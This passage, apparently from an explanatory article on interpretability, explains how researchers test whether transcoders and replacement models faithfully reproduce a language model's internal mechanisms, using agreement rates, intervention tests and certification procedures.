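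Comparing outputs on the repeated list doesn't reveal the memorised feature, because the transcoder still gives the right answer there. Slightly changing the first number does reveal it, since only the first output changes in the original, while the memorised feature affects all three outputs in the transcoder. Olah therefore tried adding a training penalty for any difference in how the two respond to small changes. This largely removed the memorised feature, although other features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents these results as preliminary, with low confidence, and notes that a transcoder might satisfy the penalty without copying the mechanism.

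A transcoder has less freedom to differ from the original model than a stand-in that copies only final answers, because it has to match the output of every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory matched after every step would probably be the same program. But matching every layer is a weaker safeguard for cross-layer transcoders, the type that Ameisen and colleagues use, because their features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical model whose workings are known. Where the original calculates an intermediate result and uses it in a later step, the transcoder can go straight from the input to the final result. The usual penalties on active features can encourage this shortcut. The evidence that it also happens in real language models is preliminary.

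### Testing with interventions

An intervention test changes something inside the original, makes the corresponding change in the stand-in, and compares the effects. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses an example in which Claude Haiku 3.5 has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A diagram derived from a replacement model shows a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer "Austin". The diagram is only a hypothesis about Claude until someone changes the feature and observes the effect on Claude's own output. If replacing "Texas" with another state produced that state's capital, the intermediate step would be much more credible.

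Ameisen and colleagues ran tests of this kind on a larger scale. They made the same change to the activity in a local replacement model and in the original, then compared the resulting changes one layer later. The cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means that the two changes point in the same direction and 0 means that their directions are unrelated. The differences grew considerably over later layers. They also used the replacement model to estimate how strongly one feature influences another, and these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing the first feature. So the local replacement models, whose outputs match the original's perfectly, are a useful but imperfect guide to its mechanisms.

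#### Which interventions to test

The result of an intervention test depends on the interventions, just as an agreement rate depends on the inputs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) considers tests that run a model on one input but swap in some internal values from another. A stand-in might match the original when each value has a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but not when the chance is 50 percent. Researchers should therefore say how they chose their interventions.

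They should also report how uncertain the result is. If a researcher fixes the number of random tests, n, in advance, the measured disagreement under intervention is within ε of the true rate with 95 percent confidence when

n ≥ ln(40) / (2ε²)

A margin of 5 percentage points requires 738 tests. Asiaee also provides intervals that remain valid if the researcher stops early based on the results or focuses on interventions that seem likely to fail.

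#### Certifying agreement under intervention

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) shows why interventions can reveal differences between classifiers that ordinary inputs never will. Its images contain three handwritten digits. The first is a pointer, which selects the left of the other two digits if the pointer is below 5 and the right one otherwise. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is at least 5. In the training images, digits of 5 or more are close to red and smaller digits are close to green, so a rule based on shape and one based on colour give every training image the same label.

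Image networks trained on 60,000 of these pictures made no errors on new ones. The shape rule agreed with them 100 percent of the time, so it would have seemed a perfect stand-in. But when the researchers edited one digit in an image, the networks disagreed with the shape rule 26 percent of the time. The colour rule disagreed with the shape rule equally often, and Khanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to read colour.

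More images of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose two explanations fit all the ordinary images but disagree on 26 percent of the edited images. By the triangle inequality, any set of predictions about the edited images must differ from at least one of the explanations on 13 percent or more. Either explanation could be the true one, so no amount of ordinary data can guarantee an error rate below 13 percent. But when one digit in ten had a random colour during training, the networks' disagreement with the shape rule on edited images fell to 3 percent.

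Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing interventions:

1. List all the candidate explanations that fit the ordinary data.
2. Find an intervention on which some of the candidates disagree, preferably a small one.
3. Try it on the original and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no allowed intervention up to a chosen size can separate the remaining candidates.

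Several explanations may remain, but if the true one was on the list, they must all agree with the original, within a chosen tolerance, on every allowed intervention up to that size, including untested ones.

The test used 18 networks designed so that a single internal value represented each digit. When recolouring could cover up to half the range from green to red, certifying a network's behaviour on an image took an average of 13.6 edits. The certificates held in all 1,728 runs in which the true explanation was on the list.

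If the true explanation is missing from the candidates, the procedure can issue a false certificate without warning. In three of the networks, the value that seemed to represent the pointer had no effect, because the network read the pointer by another route. This value had an effect in every candidate explanation, so nothing prompted the procedure to test whether it did in the network. When the allowed interventions included setting this value directly, 97 percent of runs at the largest size ended in a false certificate. Twenty more interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69 percent of these false certificates. Some interventions on which all the candidates agree are therefore worth testing.

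Even a good score on many interventions may not identify a single mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that large networks often have several routes to the same output, each sufficient by itself, so incompatible explanations can all score well. Testing more varied interventions reduces the number that do. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon. Interpretability methods can likewise find plausible explanations in networks with random weights, so the paper recommends running the same analysis on such networks as a control.

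### Why test agreement first?

Agreement is still worth testing. It is easy to measure, since it needs no access to either model's internals, and a failure can save the much greater effort of testing mechanisms. Chlenski and colleagues call the similarity of two models' predictions "a useful screen". If a stand-in refuses a claim that the original approved, an explanation of the refusal cannot also explain the approval. A high disagreement rate on the relevant inputs also shows that the stand-in does not reproduce the original's behaviour there, whatever their accuracies.

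However, models that disagree can still be similar in some ways. A compressed language model can answer 6 percent of questions differently from the original model because of small rounding errors, even though most of its computation is unchanged. A replacement model with many wrong outputs may still represent one step of the original correctly, and intervening on the original can confirm this.

Researchers sometimes conclude more from a high agreement rate than it supports. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used replacement models to look for circuits in language models of four sizes, and found no circuit for extracting information in the smallest (0.6 billion parameters). The paper concludes that the quality of the replacement cannot explain the missing circuit, because the replacement matched the original's most likely next token 98.7 percent of the time. That rate does rule out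 frequent mismatches on the tested prompts. But a replacement can produce the right output while skipping a step, so the circuit could be missing from the replacement and still exist in the original.
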